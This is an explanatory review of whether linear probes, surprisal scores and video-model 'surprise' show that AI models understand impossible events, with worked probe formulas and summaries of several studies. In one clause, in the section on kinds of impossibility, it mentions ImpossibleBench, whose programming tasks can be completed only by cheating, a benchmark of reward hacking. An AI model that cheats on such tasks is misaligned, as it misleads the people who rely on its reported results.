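# Do Probing Results Show That a Model Understands Impossibility?

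## Kinds of impossibility, and how a linear probe works

A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which can contain information about the sentence that doesn't appear in the output. To find out what information they contain, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the activations. Early probes predicted grammatical features or sentence length, while more recent ones predict whether the event described in the sentence could happen.

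The sentence "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" describes an impossible event, because baking requires heating the batter and a freezer removes heat. A probe might label this sentence "impossible" using only a model's activations, and do as well on hundreds of sentences outside its training set. Whether this means the model understands that the event is impossible depends partly on which kind of impossibility the sentences describe and partly on what a probe's success is evidence of.

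### What counts as impossible

The word "cannot" expresses several kinds of impossibility. *Varieties of Modality* (2012), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the examples "No one can be both a bachelor and married", which is true because of what the words mean, and "Nothing can travel faster than light", which is true because of a law of nature. One also cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, but only because nobody has built a fast enough aeroplane.

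Philosophers often sort such claims using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A necessary truth holds in every possible world, and a contingent truth holds in some but not all. Falsehoods divide in the same way. "Paris is the capital of Spain" is a contingent falsehood, since history might have gone differently, while "Some squares are circles" is a necessary falsehood. How to classify the freezer sentence is open to dispute, because it is contingently false if the laws of nature could have been different and necessarily false if they hold in every possible world.

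Cognitive scientists classify impossibility differently. The cake example comes from seventy test items that Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote for *Shades of Zero*, a study of how people and language models handle events that never happen. Each item has one opening and four endings. Baking a cake inside an oven is probable, inside an airfryer improbable, inside a freezer impossible, and inside a sigh inconceivable. In this scheme, an impossible event breaks a law of nature (here thermodynamics), but people can still imagine a world with other laws where it happens. People can't imagine an inconceivable event under any laws, because the parts of its description don't fit together (here, a sigh has no inside).

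Hu and colleagues checked these labels by asking 149 adults to sort the items, with "nonsense" standing in for "inconceivable". People's answers matched the label 96% of the time for probable items and 83% for inconceivable ones, but only 63% for impossible ones. They called impossible items "nonsense" 24% of the time and "improbable" 12% of the time, so more than a third of their answers for these items differed from the label a probe has to learn. Some items are ambiguous. Washing your hair with a rainbow might break the laws of physics, or it might break a rule about the verb "wash", which requires a liquid. Even the cake in the freezer could be a loose description of a cake that sets in the cold, like tiramisu.

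Biological limits are even less sharp. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes items from an earlier psychology experiment, such as "Someone is about to be born with 2 wings". In that experiment, every adult accepted that someone could stay awake for five hours, 53% accepted five days, and 5% accepted five years. No single law sets the point at which staying awake becomes impossible.

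A sentence can also describe something impossible by giving a lifeless thing a role that only a living one can fill, which researchers call an animacy violation. In test sentences from *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025), a stamp discovers the cure for a disease. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) creates the same kind of violation by swapping the nouns of an ordinary sentence, so that "The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The laptop bought the teacher".

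Philosophers class sentences like these as category mistakes, a wider group that includes the standard example "The number two is blue." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, nobody has found a satisfactory definition of the term. The most popular view has been that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought this view was "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences", and others have argued that the sentences are false. The dispute matters here because, if the popular view is right, the laptop sentence describes nothing, so it doesn't describe an impossible event.

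Impossible sentences also differ in the knowledge needed to reject them. Hu and colleagues compare a hamster that lifts a refrigerator with a hamster that entertains one. The first is physically impossible, while the second fails because "entertain" needs something animate as its object. Knowing which kinds of noun a verb accepts is enough to reject the second sentence and the laptop sentence. Rejecting the first, or the sentence about the cake in the freezer, requires some knowledge of weight or heat.

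Contradictions and paradoxes do not depend on physics or on what a verb requires of its subject and object. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) sorted seventeen familiar philosophical cases into contradictions, such as a plane figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle; paradoxes, such as "This sentence is false"; and underdetermined cases, such as the claim that a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one. For the probe, Lee merged the three groups into one class, "noncoherent", and contrasted it with ordinary coherent statements. The merged class therefore includes at least one case that is not impossible, since a ship can have all its planks replaced and only its identity is in question.

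Finally, researchers call some problems and tasks impossible. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) use 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which either lack essential information or contain contradictory information. The contradictory variants resemble Lee's square circle. The variants that lack information describe possible situations. If a puzzle gives only a train's departure time, the train still arrives, but the solver cannot work out when. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses programming tasks altered so that a model can complete them only by cheating. This kind of impossibility is closer to the chess rule against castling out of check than to a law of nature. Linguists also describe some human languages as impossible, and *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) studies these.

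### One sentence, two labels

Most of these differences cause confusion only because researchers name them differently. Kauf and colleagues mark "The laptop bought the teacher" as not possible, though they grant that swapping the nouns makes such sentences only "mostly" impossible. Michaelov and colleagues also count animacy violations as impossible, reasoning that such a sentence, read literally, describes something that could not occur. Lepori and colleagues call the laptop sentence inconceivable and reserve "impossible" for violations of natural law.

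The overlap goes further than one example, because Lepori and colleagues reuse both Kauf and colleagues' sentences and the English set, by the psycholinguist Vega-Mendoza and colleagues, from which Michaelov and colleagues took theirs. So the stamp that discovers a cure is impossible in one study and inconceivable in another. When Michaelov and colleagues report how well models separate the impossible from the improbable, Lepori and colleagues would call this separating the inconceivable from the improbable. Kauf and colleagues' finding that models almost always give the possible member of a pair the higher probability applies to examples like the laptop that goes shopping, not to the freezer example.

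Lepori and colleagues draw finer distinctions, but they group the laptop and sigh sentences together. The laptop sentence violates animacy, while the sigh sentence uses an abstract noun where a physical object is needed. Hu and colleagues leave open whether people detect such oddities through one process or several. It is safest to use "impossible" for events like the cake in the freezer, "inconceivable" for the cake in the sigh, and "animacy violation" for cases like the laptop.

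### Inside a language model

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. In Gemma 3 4B, the small Google model that Lee studied, each list has 2,560 entries. The lists then go through a stack of layers, 34 in this model. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the list at "freezer" can take something in from "baked" and "cake". The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds to it:

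activations after the layer = activations before it + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

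Most current models work from left to right, so the activations at any token can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones. At "baked", they cannot reflect a freezer that has not been mentioned yet, so it matters which token a researcher takes the activations from. Lepori and colleagues use the full stop, the first token at which the model has processed the complete sentence. Lee uses the last token of a prompt that asks the model to classify a statement, just before the answer begins, when the input already includes the question of coherence. Xiros and colleagues sample twenty tokens from the solution that the model writes. Each of them also has to choose a layer, usually by training a probe at each of many layers and seeing which does best.

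### From activations to a label

For a label with two values, the linear probe has this formula:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here p is the probability that the sentence belongs to a given class, such as "impossible". The list of activations is h, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number called the bias. The product w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns w·h + b into a number between 0 and 1. If w·h + b is zero, p is 0.5.

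Imagine a toy model with only two activations at each position. At the full stop of "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" they are (2.0, 0.5), and at the full stop of the oven version they are (0.4, 1.0). Suppose that training has produced the weights (1.5, −1.0) and the bias −1.0. Then:

- Freezer: 1.5 × 2.0 − 1.0 × 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.
- Oven: 1.5 × 0.4 − 1.0 × 1.0 − 1.0 = −1.4, and σ(−1.4) ≈ 0.20.

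With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe labels the freezer sentence impossible and the oven sentence possible.

Training uses labelled examples to set the weights. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them step by step so that the probe gives more probability to the correct labels. The usual penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave the correct label. For the freezer sentence this is about 0.20. If the probe had given "impossible" a probability of only 0.20, the penalty would have been about 1.6. Training changes only w and b, not the language model.

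The toy example can be drawn on graph paper, with each sentence as a point and the probe as a straight line with "impossible" on one side. With 2,560 activations, the line becomes a flat boundary in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and w is the direction at right angles to it. This is why researchers speak of a direction for a property. Lepori and colleagues find a direction without fitting a probe, by averaging the differences between the activations for sentences of two categories.

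The classifier is deliberately simple because a more flexible one might itself compute the property from other information in the activations. A high score would then be evidence more about the classifier than about the model.

### Scoring a probe

Even a linear probe can fit its training examples without learning anything that generalizes. Lee had 85 prompts, and a probe on Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 weights. With so many more weights than examples, some setting of the weights will fit almost any assignment of labels, including a random one. So we should judge the probe by its score on held-out examples, which it was not trained on.

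Holding out individual sentences for testing may not be enough. If the probe trains on "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" and the test contains "Inside a freezer, someone baked a cake", a good result shows little more than that the probe remembers the words "cake" and "freezer". Lee dealt with this by grouping each statement with its three rewordings and its coherent counterpart, then training the probe on four fifths of the groups and testing it on the remaining fifth. Lee repeated this with a different fifth each time until every group had been used for testing.

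Plain accuracy, the share of correct labels, is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Of Lee's 85 prompts, 68 were noncoherent and 17 coherent, so a rule that always answers "noncoherent" is right 80% of the time. When asked for its own verdict, the model classified 63 of the 68 noncoherent prompts and 7 of the 17 coherent ones correctly. That is 70 out of 85, or 82.4%, only slightly better than the rule. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for each class. The model's rates are 92.6% and 41.2%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the rule.

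Both measures depend on where the cut-off lies, but the AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not. It is the chance that a probe scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Suppose a probe gives two impossible sentences scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three possible ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The impossible sentence scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If every score were half as large, a cut-off at 0.5 would label all five sentences possible and balanced accuracy would drop to 0.50, but the AUC would stay at 0.83. Random guessing again gives 0.5 on average. Xiros and colleagues report their probes' results as AUC, which suits a collection where unsolvable problems outnumber solvable ones by more than three to one.

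Some studies use minimal pairs, each made of two sentences that differ in only one respect, such as a single word. The probe's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the right sentence higher, and guessing would get half right on average. Researchers can also use minimal pairs without a probe by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences.

### Decodable, tracked, used, understood

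A high score on held-out sentences shows that impossibility is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict the label from the activations. Similarly, a passer-by who sees a family wearing coats indoors can guess that the house is cold.

The claim that a model tracks impossibility is stronger than the claim that impossibility can be decoded from its activations. To track impossibility, an internal signal has to follow the property itself, even when its usual correlates are removed. Decodability does not guarantee this. For example, baking a cake in a freezer is impossible, but the phrase is also an unusual combination of words, and a probe that had picked up only the unusualness could score well on many collections of sentences.

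The model uses the signal if its later computation and behaviour depend on it. A thermostat uses the temperature, since it switches the boiler on when the reading falls. A thermometer can be perfectly accurate without controlling anything. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can likewise hold information that no later computation uses. Use does not guarantee tracking either, since a thermostat above a radiator controls the boiler with a reading that is wrong for the rest of the house.

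Understanding something requires more than using a signal about it. A thermostat uses the temperature to control the heating, but unlike a heating engineer, it doesn't understand why the house is cold and can't predict what will happen if you open a window or bleed the radiators. In the cake example, comparable understanding would at least include the connection between the freezer and heat, so that the verdict would change if someone baked the cake in a working oven inside a walk-in freezer. Philosophers disagree about what else understanding requires and whether a language model could have it.

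## Evidence from the probabilities models give to impossible events

The simplest way to look for knowledge of impossibility in a model is to check the probability it gives to each possible next word. If a model has learned that freezers can't bake cakes, it should give "freezer" a low probability after "Someone baked a cake inside a". This test uses no classifier or training labels, so there is no probe that could have learned the distinction by itself. But a word can be unlikely for many reasons besides impossibility.

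### Scoring a sentence

A left-to-right model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence:

P(sentence) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The product of a text's token probabilities quickly becomes tiny as the text gets longer, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Surprisal is this sum with the sign reversed, so a higher surprisal means a less expected text.

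Suppose a model has processed "Someone baked a cake inside". It gives "an" a probability of 0.3 and then "oven" 0.4, while it gives "a" 0.6 and then "freezer" 0.002. Using natural logarithms:

- "an oven": 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, a surprisal of about 2.1.
- "a freezer": 0.6 × 0.002 = 0.0012, a surprisal of about 6.7.

Longer endings have more total surprisal because they have more tokens. Hu and colleagues therefore average over the tokens of the ending, which gives about 1.1 for the oven and 3.4 for the freezer. Some older models, such as Google's BERT, fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. For these, Kauf and colleagues hid each token in turn and summed the log probabilities the model gave to the hidden tokens.

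A single probability score means little, because almost any particular ten-word sentence is extremely improbable. Researchers therefore compare the scores of the two sentences in a minimal pair. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces this method to 2018, when Marvin and Linzen used it to test whether models handle grammar such as subject-verb agreement. A later collection, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs. When two sentences differ only in their last word, the words before it contribute equally to both scores and cancel out.

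The method also works on base models, which have been trained only to predict text and may not answer questions reliably. Its weakness is that it measures the probability of a particular wording. For example, a model asked for the capital of France may divide its probability between "Paris" and "PARIS", so each spelling gets less probability than the answer does in total.

### From predicting words to knowing about events

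Kauf and colleagues' case for treating these scores as knowledge of events is that people mostly describe things that happen, so learning which events are common helps a model predict their words. After "Donna used the shampoo to wash her filthy", "hair" is a better guess than "car", and making that guess takes some knowledge of what people do with shampoo. If models pick up such knowledge, they should give plausible sentences a higher probability than implausible ones made from the same words.

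Kauf and colleagues tested five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), on three sets of sentence pairs. A model's score was the share of pairs in which it gave the plausible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score about 0.50. They scored people the same way, using average plausibility ratings.

| Type of pair | Plausible | Implausible | People | Models (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
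| Animacy violation (128 pairs) | The teacher bought the laptop | The laptop bought the teacher | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Unusual object (395 pairs) | The actor won the award | The actor won the battle | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Reversed roles, clear-cut (38 pairs) | The cop is arresting the criminal | The criminal is arresting the cop | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Reversed roles (129 pairs) | The nanny tutored the boy | The boy tutored the nanny | 0.95 | 0.78 |

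The first row, where most pairs contrast a possible event with an impossible one, has the best score by a clear margin. In the other rows, the implausible event is merely unlikely.

Much simpler systems also did well on these pairs, which weakens the 0.96 as evidence that models distinguish what can happen from what can't. A small network trained on only one million words scored 0.80, and a system that used statistics on which words fill which grammatical roles scored 0.90. On the pairs in the last row, three of the four simple systems were at chance. Kauf and colleagues suggest that models may succeed on the laptop sentences by learning from text which kinds of noun each verb accepts. They recommend also testing impossible events that break no such rule, such as "She gave birth to her mother" or "After 10 coin tosses, she got 12 heads."

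The scores also depend heavily on things unrelated to plausibility. Kauf and colleagues put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that people rated the plausible sentence in an animacy pair 0.78 higher on average than the implausible one, while the models' scores differed by only 0.19. The models' scores for the two versions of a sentence were positively correlated (0.57 to 0.95), whereas people's ratings had a slight negative correlation. A sentence made of rare words gets a low probability in either order. Most of the models failed on the pair "The milliner adorned the fedora" and "The fedora adorned the milliner", perhaps because milliners (hat makers) seldom appear in the training text.

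The models also scored synonymous sentences inconsistently. People gave nearly the same ratings to "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", with a correlation of 0.90 across such pairs. The models' correlations were between 0.27 and 0.56. Their scores were far more consistent between active and passive versions of a sentence, with correlations of at least 0.79. A model's score for a sentence therefore depends partly on its vocabulary. A model can rank the two sentences in a well-matched pair, but we can't tell from one sentence's score whether the event is possible.

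### Events that never happen

The laptop sentences do not show whether probabilities also reflect violations of natural law. Hu and colleagues tested this with their seventy items, such as the cake in an oven, an airfryer, a freezer or a sigh. Neither the freezer version nor the sigh version has ever happened, so a model that only matched the frequency of events should give them similar probabilities.

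People rate impossible and inconceivable events as about equally likely. Besides the 149 adults who sorted the events into categories, another fifty rated how likely each event was on a slider from 0 to 100. The average was 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable ones, 5.0 for impossible ones and 4.2 for inconceivable ones. The difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from noise. Since people can still sort impossible from inconceivable events, they must be using something other than how likely the events seem.

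Hu and colleagues computed the average surprisal of each ending in three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, from 124 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They added a full stop to each ending so that it couldn't be read as the start of a longer phrase. In all five models, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings, and was higher still for ungrammatical ones, such as "baking a cake inside grasp". The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for how common each ending was. The inconceivable endings contained more common words than the others, which should have made them less surprising.

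The researchers also tested a system that has no neural network and counts token sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. It did not separate the four categories, so the models' success is unlikely to come from having seen some of these phrases more often than others. The comparison is less informative about looser associations between words. When a sequence isn't in the collection, the counting system falls back on a shorter one and ignores the earlier words. It may then lose the connection between "baking" and "freezer", while a neural model can learn that words about cooking tend to occur together. An oven, an airfryer and a freezer are all kitchen appliances, unlike a sigh, and that alone could explain some of the gap between impossible and inconceivable endings. Word associations don't explain the gap between improbable and impossible endings as easily, since a boulder has no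 more to do with pumpkins than a leaf does, yet only the boulder could smash one.

Hu and colleagues also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten stages of its training, from two billion to two trillion tokens. The model's probabilities first separated ungrammatical endings from the rest, then impossible endings from inconceivable ones, and later improbable endings from impossible ones. This is similar to findings that young children often call improbable events impossible, though the researchers warn against directly comparing model training with child development. The order also fits the idea that a model learns which words belong together before it learns what can physically happen, such as whether a cake would bake at minus eighteen degrees.

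Inconceivable events might differ in kind from other events, just as a program that calculates square roots returns an answer for 45 but an error for the word "dog". Or all events might lie on one scale of likelihood, with "inconceivable" as the label for the lowest part. The models' probabilities show that the statistics of text are enough to separate the categories on average, but human likelihood ratings show that people probably don't separate them that way. Hu and colleagues think their results fit best with people and models reaching similar groupings by different computations, although they haven't ruled out the alternatives. If so, a model could give the sigh cake a lower probability than the freezer cake without registering that the sigh cake makes no sense.

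### Explorers, brakes and parking tickets

Possible events are usually more typical than impossible ones, and the words that describe them are usually more closely related to the rest of the sentence. In most pairs, therefore, a model that follows typicality or relatedness will also choose the possible event. Michaelov and colleagues built pairs in which these cues point in different directions. One of their English items begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings:

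| Ending | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

All three cues favour "doctor" over "stamp", so comparing those words can't reveal which cue a model relies on. Comparing "guest" with "medication" can, because only a guest could discover a cure, but medication is much more closely related to disease.

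The comparisons covered 35 base models from ten families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Each comparison used 154 English sentence pairs and 57 Mandarin ones. A model was correct when it gave the possible sentence the higher probability. When the possible event was typical, the models were usually correct, though less often if the impossible word was related to the context. Replacing the typical event with an unusual one lowered their scores further. On pairs like guest and medication, no model did better than chance in either language, and the average score was below chance. The models gave "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", although only the explorer could give a ticket.

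Models often improve with size and training, so Michaelov and colleagues repeated the English tests on Pythia, a family of models with published copies saved throughout training. They tested ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at twenty points in training. Scores on the other comparisons generally rose. On the guest and medication type, they never rose above chance, and the larger models, if anything, got worse as training went on. The same reversal appears within other families. For example, the three smallest BLOOM models scored higher than the two larger ones. A model with more training may have learned the associations between words better, and on these pairs the associations favor the wrong answer.

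A separate analysis of the English results measured relatedness and typicality on continuous scales instead of sorting words into groups. Each affected the probabilities when the other was held constant. The frequency of the critical word also affected them, and the researchers think later work should examine this confound.

These results are strong evidence that relatedness can outweigh possibility in a model's probabilities, but every impossible sentence is an animacy violation, so a similar test for the freezer cake might turn out differently. An earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, which Michaelov and colleagues describe, comes closer to the cake example. In one story, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Leaves are odd but would work, and water would not. The researchers who first wrote the items had balanced how related the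 two words are to the story. GPT-3 gave the workable option a higher probability on average, while two older models did not do so consistently. This suggests that at least one larger model was sensitive to the physical difference when relatedness was controlled. But the experiment's results were reported as averages, not as the share of items that GPT-3 got right.

The 35 models that Michaelov and colleagues tested all date from before mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on the models of 2026. The companies with the strongest current models generally don't release base versions, so outsiders couldn't easily run the same test on them. A low score on this test also doesn't predict how a current chat assistant would reply if asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket, since it would almost certainly say no.

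That difference between expecting a word and judging an event exists in people too. In one experiment that Michaelov and colleagues cite, people read about a visit to a popular art museum, followed by the unfinished sentence "I finally got in after waiting in a long". They anticipated "painting" more strongly than "toothbrush", although neither makes sense, because paintings belong in museums. Yet people readily give low plausibility ratings to sentences like the brake one. Researchers who compare a model's probabilities with human plausibility ratings are therefore comparing something like anticipation with something like judgement. Kauf and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest reading times as a fairer human measure.

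### Several causes, one number

Linguists have run into the same problem when using probability to study grammar. To them, an "impossible" sentence is one that breaks the grammatical rules of its language, whatever event it describes. Many studies have found that models give ungrammatical sentences lower probabilities than matched grammatical ones, and some researchers take this as a sign that the models have learned the rules. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) object in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* that these studies included only one kind of fault.

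They compare the inference to detecting too much salt in a dish by watching the diner's face. If the only dishes are salty and unsalted ones, a grimace reliably identifies the salty one. In an ordinary restaurant, the diner may be grimacing at something else, such as too much oregano.

So they added other faults. Each set of sentences began with an ordinary one, "John was craving a glass of cold water", and replaced the last two words:

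- "cold beer" is grammatical and normal, but less frequent.
- "water cold" is ungrammatical.
- "cold tears" is grammatical but an odd thing to crave.
- "cold laptops" is grammatical, but nobody can drink a laptop.

The researchers tested eight models, the newest of them Olmo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters, on fifty sentences of each type. If surprisal tracked grammar in particular, the ungrammatical "water cold" sentences should have caused the largest increase over the ordinary sentences, but the "cold laptops" sentences caused a larger one in all eight models. The tears sentences were about as surprising as the ungrammatical ones in seven models and more surprising in the eighth. The scores for the different faults overlapped too much for anyone to identify a sentence's fault from its score.

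The experiment shows only that one number per sentence doesn't separate grammatical faults from semantic ones. Models may still be able to tell them apart. Part of the result may also come from the materials. "Water cold" reverses words that fit the context, whereas "laptops" introduces a noun unrelated to thirst. This is the same relatedness effect that Michaelov and colleagues found, and it raises the surprisal of the semantic faults apart from any effect of the fault itself.

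Defenders of the probability method have an answer when the subject is grammar. We can think of a sentence's probability as the probability that someone wants to express a certain message, multiplied by the probability that they would express it in those words. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), a minimal pair consists of two sentences that express the same message, one of which contains a single error. The message is equally likely for both, so any difference in probability must come from the wording.

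This answer doesn't work for impossibility. A sentence about a cake in a freezer and one about a cake in an oven can't express the same message, because the impossibility is part of the message. Changing whether an event is possible changes what the sentence is about, and therefore how often people write about such things and which other words usually go with them. Researchers can balance these factors one at a time, as Michaelov and colleagues did with relatedness, but they can't design sentences that remove them all, as researchers studying grammar can.

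### Surprise at impossible videos

Researchers who study infants faced a version of this problem decades earlier. Babies can't say whether an event is impossible, so psychologists developed the violation-of-expectation method. They show an infant two similar scenes, one of them physically impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If the infant looks longer at the impossible scene, they infer that the infant expected the ball to go on existing. Looking time also has several causes, since a baby may prefer one scene for other reasons. Experimenters try to reduce this problem by first showing similar scenes until the infants get used to them.

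Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the method to V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. During training, V-JEPA receives videos with parts hidden and learns to predict them. It predicts lists of numbers that represent the hidden parts, not the pixels themselves. To test it, the researchers show it the first frames of a video, have it predict the representation of the later frames, and measure how far the prediction is from the representation of what actually happens. They call this prediction error "surprise". The score for a pair of videos is:

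surprise score = error on the impossible video − error on the possible video

A positive score counts as correct, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in the IntPhys benchmark, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. Two multimodal language models, which can take video as well as text, and a model that predicts pixels did little better than untrained networks.

The untrained networks are an important control because they have learned nothing, yet they do better than chance on some tests. On GRASP's videos about whether an object has enough support, these networks, whose settings are random, were right 58% of the time. The possible and impossible videos must therefore differ in some superficial way that even a random network responds to. V-JEPA scored 98% on the same videos, but for solidity and collision it showed no reliable gain over the untrained networks.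 Garrido and colleagues still conclude that V-JEPA has an "understanding" of several physical principles. For each property, they chose the number of frames each model saw to maximize its score.

The high score was not repeated on a harder test. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, uses 1,416 realistic videos with moving cameras and objects that pass out of sight for longer. Both versions of the benchmark group their videos in fours, so that the same motion is possible in one video and impossible in another. For example, a silver ball that rolls straight on is behaving normally if the path is clear, but has passed through a solid object if there is a brick in the way. To succeed, a model must therefore relate the motion to the brick rather than treat one kind of motion as suspicious.

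V-JEPA scored 98% on the first IntPhys benchmark but only about 54% on the second. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5% on the second, and the best multimodal language model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%. The scores on the second are each model's best from about a dozen runs with different settings. The majority vote of three people was right 96.4% of the time. These 2025 models are now old, but the drop is still informative because the principles tested had hardly changed between the two benchmarks.

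One possible explanation is that V-JEPA had learned regularities of the first benchmark's simple scenes rather than general principles about objects. Another is that it had learned the principles, but its prediction error in complicated scenes mostly reflects other things, such as shadows, camera movement, or the difficulty of remembering an object that is out of sight. Probing results somewhat favour the first explanation. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes on the activations of several video models, which avoids using prediction error. On IntPhys 2, every model scored only 55% to 68%, far below its results on the older benchmarks.

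There is also direct evidence that other things influence the error. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) plotted V-JEPA's surprise frame by frame for pairs of videos from IntPhys 2. The curves for possible and impossible videos had nearly the same shape, so small fluctuations could decide which had the higher average. The V-JEPA models they tested scored between 50% and 54%, whether trained on millions of hours of video or on a few hundred hours from cameras worn by small children.

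Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested whether the extra error occurs where the impossible event does. They marked the part of each video where the violation becomes visible and compared the error there with the error over the whole picture. On 150 pairs, a small V-JEPA model trained on video from children's head cameras was right by both measures on 47, wrong by both on 60, right only in the marked area on 24, and right only over the whole picture on 19. In those last 19 pairs, the model is credited with noticing an impossible event although the extra error lies somewhere else. They make up more than a quarter of its 66 correct answers by the usual measure. The model scored 44% by that measure, which is below chance, so some of the disagreement is probably noise, and the pattern might be different in a model that performed well. Larger models kept fairly high scores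 in the marked areas for one physical principle, that objects don't change their properties.

Ordinary visual changes can raise or lower the prediction error. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found that freezing a video on one frame could raise the error, although a motionless scene breaks no law of physics, and that changing the colour throughout a clip could lower it.

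Despite this, researchers still use surprise to assess whether a model has learned physics. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), a video model's surprise was consistently higher when an object jumped to a random new place than when nothing unusual happened. But the jump also changes many pixels at once. The paper includes a comparison in which the object suddenly changes colour instead. This is the right kind of control, because a model that had learned physics should respond more to the jump than to an equally conspicuous change of colour.

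### What a low probability leaves open

An impossible event can be very probable as text. Hu and colleagues give the example "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", where "dragon" is an excellent prediction for the next word. Context can also change a sentence's probability without making the event possible. According to research that Kauf and colleagues cite, both people and language models have difficulty with sentences like the one about the laptop that buys a teacher, but a suitable story beforehand removes that difficulty. No level of surprisal could therefore mark the point at which events become impossible, however good the model was at predicting text.

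Differences in probability within a pair are more informative, but how informative depends on what else differs between the sentences. If possibility, typicality and relatedness all favour the same sentence, a high score is weak evidence that the model is sensitive to possibility, because we know from the pairs about explorers and brakes that relatedness can outweigh it. A high score on pairs where relatedness favours the impossible sentence would be much better evidence. Studies haven't yet varied these factors independently for violations of natural law, such as the cake in the freezer.

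A poor score is also ambiguous. Training rewards a model for matching what people write, and knowing whether an event could happen is only one of many things that help. A model's activations might contain a reliable signal that the brake sentence is impossible, but the strong association between brakes and cars might still make the sentence more probable than its rival. We can't tell from the output alone whether the signal is missing or outweighed, so Lepori and colleagues look for it in the activations.

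## Directions in a model's activations that separate possible from impossible events

A model can give the brake sentence a higher probability than the explorer sentence even when its activations contain information about which event is possible. Kauf and colleagues looked for this information with linear probes, using the sentence pairs from their study of probabilities.

### Probes for plausibility

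For each of their five models, they trained a separate probe on every layer to label single sentences as plausible or implausible. Each probe received the activations at one token that summarizes the sentence. In left-to-right models such as GPT-2, this was an end-of-text marker they added after the sentence. They split the data into ten parts and kept "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" in the same part, so that no probe was trained on one and tested on the other.

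People disagree about how plausible some of the sentences are, so it wouldn't be fair to expect a perfect score. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on only the average plausibility rating that people had given each sentence. The table compares this classifier's accuracy with the approximate accuracy of the probes in the last third of each model's layers, from the worst model to the best. "Laptop" stands for the animacy violations and their possible versions, and "nanny" for pairs like the one about the nanny who tutors the boy.

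| Training sentences | Test sentences | Classifier with human ratings | Probes on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Laptop | 0.98 | no reliable difference from 0.98 |
| Nanny | Nanny | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.79 |
| Laptop | Nanny | 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.65 |
| Nanny | Laptop | 0.98 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| Active voice | Passive voice | 0.91 | 0.53 to 0.79 |

On the laptop sentences, the probes did as well as a classifier that used people's ratings. But a probe can succeed here with very little information about events. In the active voice, the possible version names the living thing first, so a probe only needs to detect whether the first noun is animate. This method can't work on the nanny sentences, where both nouns name people, and probes trained on the laptop sentences scored only slightly above chance on them.

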